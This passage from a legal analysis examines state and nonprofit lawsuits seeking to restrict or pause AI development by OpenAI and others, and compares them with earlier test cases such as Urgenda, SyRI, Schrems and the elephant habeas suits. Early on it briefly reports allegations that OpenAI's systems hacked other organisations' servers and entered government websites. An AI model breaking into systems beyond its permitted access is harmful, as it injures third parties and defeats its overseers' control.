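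Uthmeier's deception claim begins with advertising. He alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and promoted it for managing health care without disclosing in the advertisements that it can be wrong. The usual remedy is to make a company withdraw a false claim or add a warning. His unfairness claim concerns the product itself and includes the allegation that OpenAI offered a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". A judge who upheld that claim would have to decide what testing is adequate, and any order based on it would set a safety standard for OpenAI.

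Uthmeier's demands grew over the summer. When he announced the suit, he wanted OpenAI to pay and to add parental controls to ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Uthmeier cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other organisations' servers and entered government websites. He also said that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026).

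The September request does not fit the June suit well. The hacking victims were not consumers misled by an advertisement. Uthmeier can argue that the incidents prove OpenAI's safety claims false, but an order to stop making those claims would be enough to remedy that. His complaint also asked the court to stop unlawful practices "in the State of Florida", but OpenAI is based in San Francisco and builds models for users everywhere.

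Uthmeier's request was still pending on 13 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After he filed it, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing alone does not show that the suit caused the pause. Without a court order, OpenAI can decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough to resume training.

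The only reported ruling in the Florida case is about which court should hear it. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, finding no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. Uthmeier had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, although he used a federal law on children's privacy as evidence of what counts as unfair. *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge also found "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that doctrine, federal law displaces state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in the Florida court that federal law overrides particular state rules, so the ruling did not decide that states are free to regulate AI, though someone could easily cite it for that.

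### Eight more states

In October eight other states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are "aligned with human values".

Here too, the remedy does not closely match the alleged wrong, since a chatbot can encourage a teenager to self-harm without being able to improve itself. The eight states would allow a model's development to continue only if the model is aligned, so their judges would need a way to test for alignment. Separate suits could also produce different definitions of "aligned".

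### Who may sue

A state attorney general can sue without having suffered any loss. Florida's Act authorises Uthmeier to sue in the public interest. California's attorney general has similar authority under the Unfair Competition Law, which he has used against an education company (California Attorney General, *Complaint*).

Private plaintiffs have a harder time because, since 2004, they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A fear of human extinction would not be enough. However, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify if it diverts staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. The nonprofits may therefore be able to rely on earlier work to protect people from AI,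 if they can show that these companies' practices made it necessary.

Suing in state court helps the four nonprofits because Article III of the Constitution limits only federal courts. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court. A ruling that the nonprofits may sue in San Francisco would therefore be weak support for a similar federal suit.

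### What harm a plaintiff must show

An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so proof of past harm is not enough to obtain one. The test is stricter for an order before trial. In Vermont, a man named Brunell asked a court for an emergency order against software updates that he said would end four "autonomous presences". The judge's ruling states that an applicant for such an order must show "immediate and irreparable injury" and calls an injunction an extraordinary remedy. The judge attributed the phrase "autonomous presences" to Brunell, so the ruling is not authority that software can be an autonomous presence.

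The intrusions are the nonprofits' best-documented harm, but a judge could respond to them by requiring more secure testing rather than a freeze. The most serious harm, a catastrophe, would justify a freeze, but the nonprofits would have to persuade the judge that these companies' next models posed a real threat of one. A September Law360 article, "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast," discussed this problem. The nonprofits' best reply is that judges can stop a threatened nuisance before it injures anyone, and that compensation after a catastrophe would be useless.

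Florida may have less to prove about irreparable harm, because courts there have sometimes presumed it when a government enforces a statute that provides for injunctions. Uthmeier would still have to show that he was likely to win the underlying case, and OpenAI could argue that its pause in training makes an urgent order unnecessary.

### Free speech defences

Judge Conway did not decide in *Garcia* whether a chatbot's output is speech, so none of these plaintiffs can rely on her ruling to settle that question. A company's First Amendment defence will depend on what the order forbids. An order against breaking into a database would raise few First Amendment problems, because breaking in is not protected speech. An order against publishing a new model is more vulnerable, because the company could argue that the judge was suppressing speech before anyone had heard it.

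Keeping every minor off ChatGPT would also be hard to defend. The age checks that the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton* were for pornography, which states may keep from children. In *Brown*, the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A complete ban would cover homework help as well as conversations about suicide.

Uthmeier's complaint also lists ChatGPT's "use of first-person pronouns" among OpenAI's deceptions, arguing that it falsely suggests human characteristics. A judge who agreed might order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from writing "I". Uthmeier treats the pronoun as a statement by OpenAI about its product, which would help him because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But he would have to show that reasonable users are misled, and many people who read "I" in a chatbot's reply know they are using software.

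AI companies have used free-speech arguments against state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". xAI also challenged a California law requiring transparency about AI systems. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, though that refusal is not a final ruling that the law is constitutional. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* urges the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal.

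Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups representing the nonprofits in San Francisco, also filed a brief in the transparency case. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the group wants the judges to apply a lenient test that would give governments more room to require disclosure. Even a win would be of limited help in the San Francisco case, because making a company publish information restricts it much less than forbidding it to build a model.

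### Can a judge supervise a technical standard?

A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. A ban on systems "more capable" than an existing model is hard to apply, since a new system may be better at writing code and worse at chemistry. A ban on autonomous AI research would also have to distinguish a model that runs experiments by itself from one that writes code for an engineer to check. A judge could appoint an expert to monitor the company, but would still have to settle disputes about each new system.

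California judges can decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would make them do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to decide whether nursing homes had enough nurses on duty, partly because a state agency already had that task. The AI companies could make a similar argument by pointing to a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but does not ban them from training stronger models.

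The nonprofits can reply that nursing homes had a regulator with the power to enforce staffing levels, while no agency approves new AI models. This is a good argument against refusing to hear the case. It is a weaker argument for a complete freeze, because a judge who accepts the case can choose a narrower order, such as one requiring a company to isolate its test systems from the internet.

### Acting before Congress does

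Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and President Trump has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves. Swenson reports that this may change now that Democrats have won control of Congress. Supporters of the suits can argue that legislators wrote consumer-protection laws broadly so that courts could deal with unforeseen practices. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, and Congress can replace a ruling it dislikes.

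However, an injunction normally binds only the parties and those working with them. OpenAI's spokesperson made this point after Florida's request, calling for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit covers five companies, but their competitors could continue. A judge in Highlands County would also decide which models people in other states and countries can use, although those people have no vote in Florida and no part in the case.

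Court action is most justified when a plaintiff can identify a wrong that has already happened and an order would prevent the defendant from repeating it. A judge does not need a national AI policy to stop false advertising or require a company to secure its tests. Deciding how capable the next model may be is much closer to legislating, because it depends on how much risk the public should accept in return for the technology's benefits.

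AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" by slowing development together, which the users call an illegal restraint on competition (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The nonprofits, by contrast, want a judge to impose a slowdown. The two claims do not strictly conflict, since a company that obeys a court order has not made an agreement with its rivals. But each judge will consider only one side of the problem, while Congress could decide in a single statute when companies must slow down and when they may agree to do so.

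## What test cases in other fields have achieved

Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits asking a California court to halt AI development, believes that litigation can change policy. The suits against AI companies are too recent to show whether it can, but other campaigners have brought test cases for decades. Dutch climate campaigners won a court order requiring their government to cut emissions, and it roughly complied. Privacy campaigners have stopped a welfare-fraud system and two data agreements, but officials later replaced them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks judges to free elephants and chimpanzees, has yet to win a case.

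The successful suits mostly enforced an existing right or statute. Even then, the result depended on whether a government was willing and able to carry out the ruling.

### Settling the bad cases and fighting the good ones

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided court users into "one-shotters" and "repeat players". Someone injured in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurer is a repeat player because it handles many similar claims. The injured person wants compensation and has no reason to care about the next case. The insurer can afford to overpay in one dispute if that helps it in a hundred others, so it can settle cases that look likely to produce a bad rule for it and fight those that look likely to produce a good one. Over time, published precedents come to favour repeat players, even if every judge is impartial.

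Galanter's example comes from a study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a federal law on good faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, to get a favourable interpretation of the law. It could settle with dealers who had strong facts and take the others to court. The dealers mostly wanted money, so judges saw the cases that the manufacturers had chosen.

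Galanter called these ideas conjectures. Later studies of US trial courts give them some support. Governments have generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals, according to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024). But a high success rate doesn't prove that a party has shaped the law, since the law may have favoured it from the start. Galanter quotes more relevant figures on appeals. The US government took only about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

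The settlements in *Garcia* and *Bartz* prevented appeals, which fits the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because both companies also had ordinary reasons to avoid a trial.

Campaign groups such as PETA and the Artificial Inventor Project can be repeat players too. But a group that sues to get a ruling finds it harder than an insurer to settle quietly when a case goes badly, as PETA discovered in the macaque lawsuit.

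Galanter also warned that a good rule may never reach the people it is meant to help. He cited a survey in which almost a third of consumers who had won in New York City's small claims court could not collect their money.

### Do rulings produce social change?

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts rarely bring about significant social change by themselves. His best-known evidence concerns schools. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racial segregation in state schools was unconstitutional. Ten years later, only about 1.2 per cent of black children in the eleven states of the old Confederacy went to school with white children. Congress then allowed officials to withhold federal money from segregated schools, and in 1965 it greatly increased the money available. By the 1972–73 school year, the figure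 was above 90 per cent.

Rosenberg concluded that judges depend on others to enforce their rulings and seldom move far ahead of politicians. A ruling can work if elected officials support it and the people who must carry it out have a reason to do so, as southern school districts did once they stood to lose federal funds. The figures don't prove that *Brown* was useless, because Congress might not have acted without it. Rosenberg found few signs that the ruling had inspired the civil rights movement or the politicians, and this finding remains the most disputed part of his book.

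Michael McCann thought this approach missed much of what litigation does. In *Rights at Work* (1994), he studied the American campaign for pay equity, which sought equal pay for jobs of similar value, such as clerical jobs held mostly by women and technical jobs held mostly by men. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit overturned the campaign's biggest victory, a judgment against the state of Washington, but the state still agreed to raise women's pay. McCann found that lawsuits helped unions recruit members, publicise the issue and bargain with employers, even though judges mostly rejected the legal theory.

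McCann and Rosenberg were partly measuring different things. Rosenberg asked whether rulings changed conditions across the country, while McCann asked what suing did for the people who sued. The unions in McCann's case were also already organised and could negotiate with the employer after losing, an advantage many campaigns lack.

Douglas NeJaime argued in *Winning Through Losing* (2011) that a movement can use a defeat in court to rally supporters, raise money and persuade legislators that judges will not solve the problem. For example, after the Supreme Court upheld a law against gay sex in *Bowers v. Hardwick* in 1986, gay rights campaigners turned to state courts and legislatures. The Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* in 2003.

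Almost any losing side can call its defeat useful, so the claim needs some later evidence, such as a judge who adopts the losing argument or a legislature that changes the law.

### Urgenda and the climate cases

In 2015 a Dutch court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, had brought the suit with about 900 citizens. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges took the 25 per cent figure from the bottom of a range that climate scientists had set out for developed countries and that the government had accepted in international negotiations.

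Statistics Netherlands first estimated the 2020 cut in emissions at 24.5 per cent and later revised it to about 25.5 per cent, so the government narrowly met its 25 per cent target. The pandemic and a mild winter helped. The government had also closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam early. National emissions rose again in 2021. The government limited production at the remaining coal-fired stations from 2022, but lifted the limit within months, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. *Urgenda* clearly changed Dutch policy, but nobody can say exactly how much of the 2020 cut it caused.

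*Urgenda* is also unusual. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, an annual survey from the London School of Economics, counts 249 new climate cases in 2025 and more than 3,600 since 1986 (Setzer and Higham 2026). Of the suits that, like *Urgenda*, challenge a government's whole climate policy, 49 have reached a country's highest court. The survey classes 18 of those outcomes as good for climate action and 31 as bad.

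Suits seeking to impose a comparable general duty on companies have done worse. At least 25 have tried to make a company change its overall business, and at least 43 have sought damages for a company's contribution to global warming. No order to change behaviour or pay has survived in these cases. Setzer and Higham report that none was made, but in 2021 a Dutch court told Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeals court overturned that order in 2024.

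Lawyers cited the government cases in more than 70 per cent of the 25 suits over companies' overall business. *Urgenda* concerned a state's obligations under a human rights treaty, which companies have not signed, so it is a weak precedent against them unless some other rule extends the duty to them.

Campaigners have had much more success with narrower claims. Campaigners and other claimants have won more than 65 per cent of the decided cases over "climate-washing", meaning misleading statements by a company or government about its climate record. Courts usually don't have to recognise a new duty in these cases, because most countries already forbid misleading advertising. Florida's claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers is closer to these cases than to *Urgenda*.

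### After a climate ruling

Winning in a high court doesn't guarantee that the ruling will be carried out. In August 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law failed to protect the right to a healthy environment, because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The court gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to add them. The legislature missed the deadline, partly because of the political crisis that followed the president's impeachment.

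The ruling still had effects. The government promised to cut emissions by 53 to 61 per cent by 2035, and a lawyer for the young claimants thinks the promise would have been weaker without the ruling. A panel of about 300 randomly chosen citizens then recommended making larger cuts sooner. Campaigners kept pressing for legislation, and by mid-2026 the National Assembly was working on an amendment.

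The opposite has happened in New York State. A 2019 statute required the state's environmental agency to issue regulations by January 2024 that would meet fixed emissions targets. The agency did not issue them, and several nonprofits sued. The agency told the judge that the regulations would cost residents too much. The judge ruled that cost did not excuse the agency from obeying a clear statute, and set a deadline of February 2026. The agency appealed, which suspended the order, and the governor began lobbying to weaken the targets. The nonprofits had a far clearer legal duty to enforce than the Korean claimants did, but less political support.

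A ruling can also affect cases its supporters never had in mind. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that planners must consider the emissions from burning oil, not just from extracting it, before they approve a well. Drilling stopped at the Surrey site, and developers abandoned a coal mine in Cumbria. But the same reasoning could require more paperwork for wind farms and nuclear power stations. An official review in 2025 recommended exempting low-carbon electricity projects from the rule.

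### SyRI and Schrems: winning and watching the system return

The Dutch government used a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. It combined tax, benefits, housing, debt and other records, and flagged people for investigation. Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government did not appeal.

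In the SyRI case, the court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim but objected that the public could not see or check how the system worked. The court could not establish whether SyRI used machine learning, because the government would not disclose the details. People sometimes describe the ruling as a ban on using AI to detect welfare fraud, but the court did not go that far, and a government could try again if it explained its system properly.

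The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that Dutch officials had continued with an adapted version of SyRI in some poor neighbourhoods. In 2024 parliament passed a law that lets four partnerships of public bodies pool personal data. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", which exaggerates the similarity, since the partnerships deal mostly with crime. SyRI did not return under its old name, and the ruling requires the designers of any successor to explain more.

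Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. EU law forbids companies to send personal data to a country that doesn't protect it adequately. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement that had allowed the transfers. The EU and the United States replaced it with Privacy Shield the next year. The court struck that down too in 2020, and a third agreement followed in 2023.

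Data kept crossing the Atlantic throughout, because companies could use standard contracts instead. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers, but the third agreement took effect before the deadline.

The replacement agreements differed from the earlier ones. Before the third agreement, President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a special court for Europeans' complaints. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a French politician's challenge to the agreement, and he appealed. Schrems's suits won some protection for Europeans but did not stop the transfers he had complained about.

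### Elephants, chimpanzees and the value of a dissent

The Nonhuman Rights Project's suits are the closest comparison for anyone who wants judges to recognise a new kind of legal person. They rely on habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. In the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, New York's highest court ruled five to two in 2022 that habeas corpus protects only human beings (New York Law Journal, *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, 2022).

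In dissent, Judge Wilson pointed out that lawyers had used habeas corpus for enslaved people when the law treated them as property. Judge Rivera, also dissenting, called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society". E&E News described the judges' decision to hear the case as significant in itself, because they accept very few.

The project called the dissents a "tremendous victory" in its statement *Lamenting a loss for Happy as we celebrate supportive dissents*. It planned to cite them elsewhere, and by its count it had persuaded three judges of New York's highest court since 2018. Besides the two dissenters, it counted Judge Fahey, who wrote sympathetically about chimpanzees in 2018 in another case the project lost.

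A Colorado case directly tested that plan. The project sued on behalf of five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs, and in January 2025 the state's highest court ruled that they could not use habeas corpus because the Colorado statute covers only a "person". In the Supreme Court of Colorado's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), Justice Berkenkotter also considered the case as if the statute did not settle the matter. She noted that the project relied mainly on one concurrence and two dissents from its own cases, and that all its petitions had failed. She wrote that its efforts were "best advanced through the legislative, not judicial, branch". The vote was 6–0, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Elephants Aren't People and Can't Sue to Leave a Zoo*, so the project did not gain another dissent.

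In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), a case about seven chimpanzees. Justice Welch would have heard it. She criticised the appeals judges for relying on an eighteenth-century jurist's reading of the Book of Genesis, and thought the court should explore whether modern knowledge of chimpanzees ought to change the law. But she did not say that the chimpanzees should win, and she did not cite the New York dissents by Wilson and Rivera. Her opinion is evidence that another judge takes the argument for changing the law seriously, but not that those dissents persuaded her.

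Other courts have made more use of the project's defeats. Berkenkotter relied on the New York majority. In a Michigan court filing, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) acknowledged that appeals judges in Hawaii had relied on the Michigan appeal ruling in deciding that two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo were not persons. It added that the ruling had also been raised against the project in Pennsylvania, where a judge dismissed its suit over five Pittsburgh Zoo elephants in February (Nonhuman Rights Project 2026, press release). Happy's case also helped prompt Utah's ban on nonhuman personhood.

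A case in Hawaii could still change this record. The state's highest court agreed in June to review the Honolulu case, and the project argued there that the elephants have a right to liberty, according to *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (blooloop, 2026). The judges were still considering the case on 10 November, according to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026). A win would be the first of its kind in the United States and would give the project a holding to cite instead of dissents.

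### What the lasting rulings had in common

The clearest difference between these campaigns is whether the claimants had an existing right or statute to enforce. Urgenda and the opponents of SyRI relied on a human rights treaty, and Schrems relied on EU data protection law. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked judges to extend an old right to animals, and the Colorado court thought a change that large should come from legislators. New York's missing climate regulations show that even a clear statute may not be enough.

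It also helps if the defendant can do what the court orders and others can check that it has. The Dutch government could close power stations, and statisticians could measure the result. The judges in *Urgenda* set the target and left the method to the politicians. The Korean judges declined to set their own figure because they found no sufficiently established way to calculate one. Meta could have stopped sending data to the United States, but it could not change American surveillance law, so the two governments had to fix the problem Schrems had identified. There is no agreed measure of an AI model's "alignment" comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

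A high court's ruling is usually more secure because the loser has nowhere left to appeal. SyRI is an exception, because a trial court's decision ended it when the government chose not to appeal. In that case, political willingness mattered more than the court's rank. South Korea's experience supports Rosenberg's view that judges need political allies, and it also supports McCann, because campaigners used the ruling to find those allies.

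These conditions come from a few famous cases, so they are only a rough guide. Even in climate law, with thousands of suits to study, researchers cannot yet say with confidence when litigation works, according to Giuseppe Naglieri's contribution to the survey by Setzer and Higham.

How long a rule lasts also depends on who can change the law behind it. The Dutch parliament cannot repeal the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could not overturn *Urgenda* simply by passing a statute. In *Finch*, the court interpreted ordinary planning regulations, which the British government can amend. New Zealand's government plans a law to shield companies from climate liability. The suits asking judges in California and Florida to restrain AI companies rely largely on state consumer-protection and unfair-competition statutes, which legislators could rewrite after a ruling they disliked.
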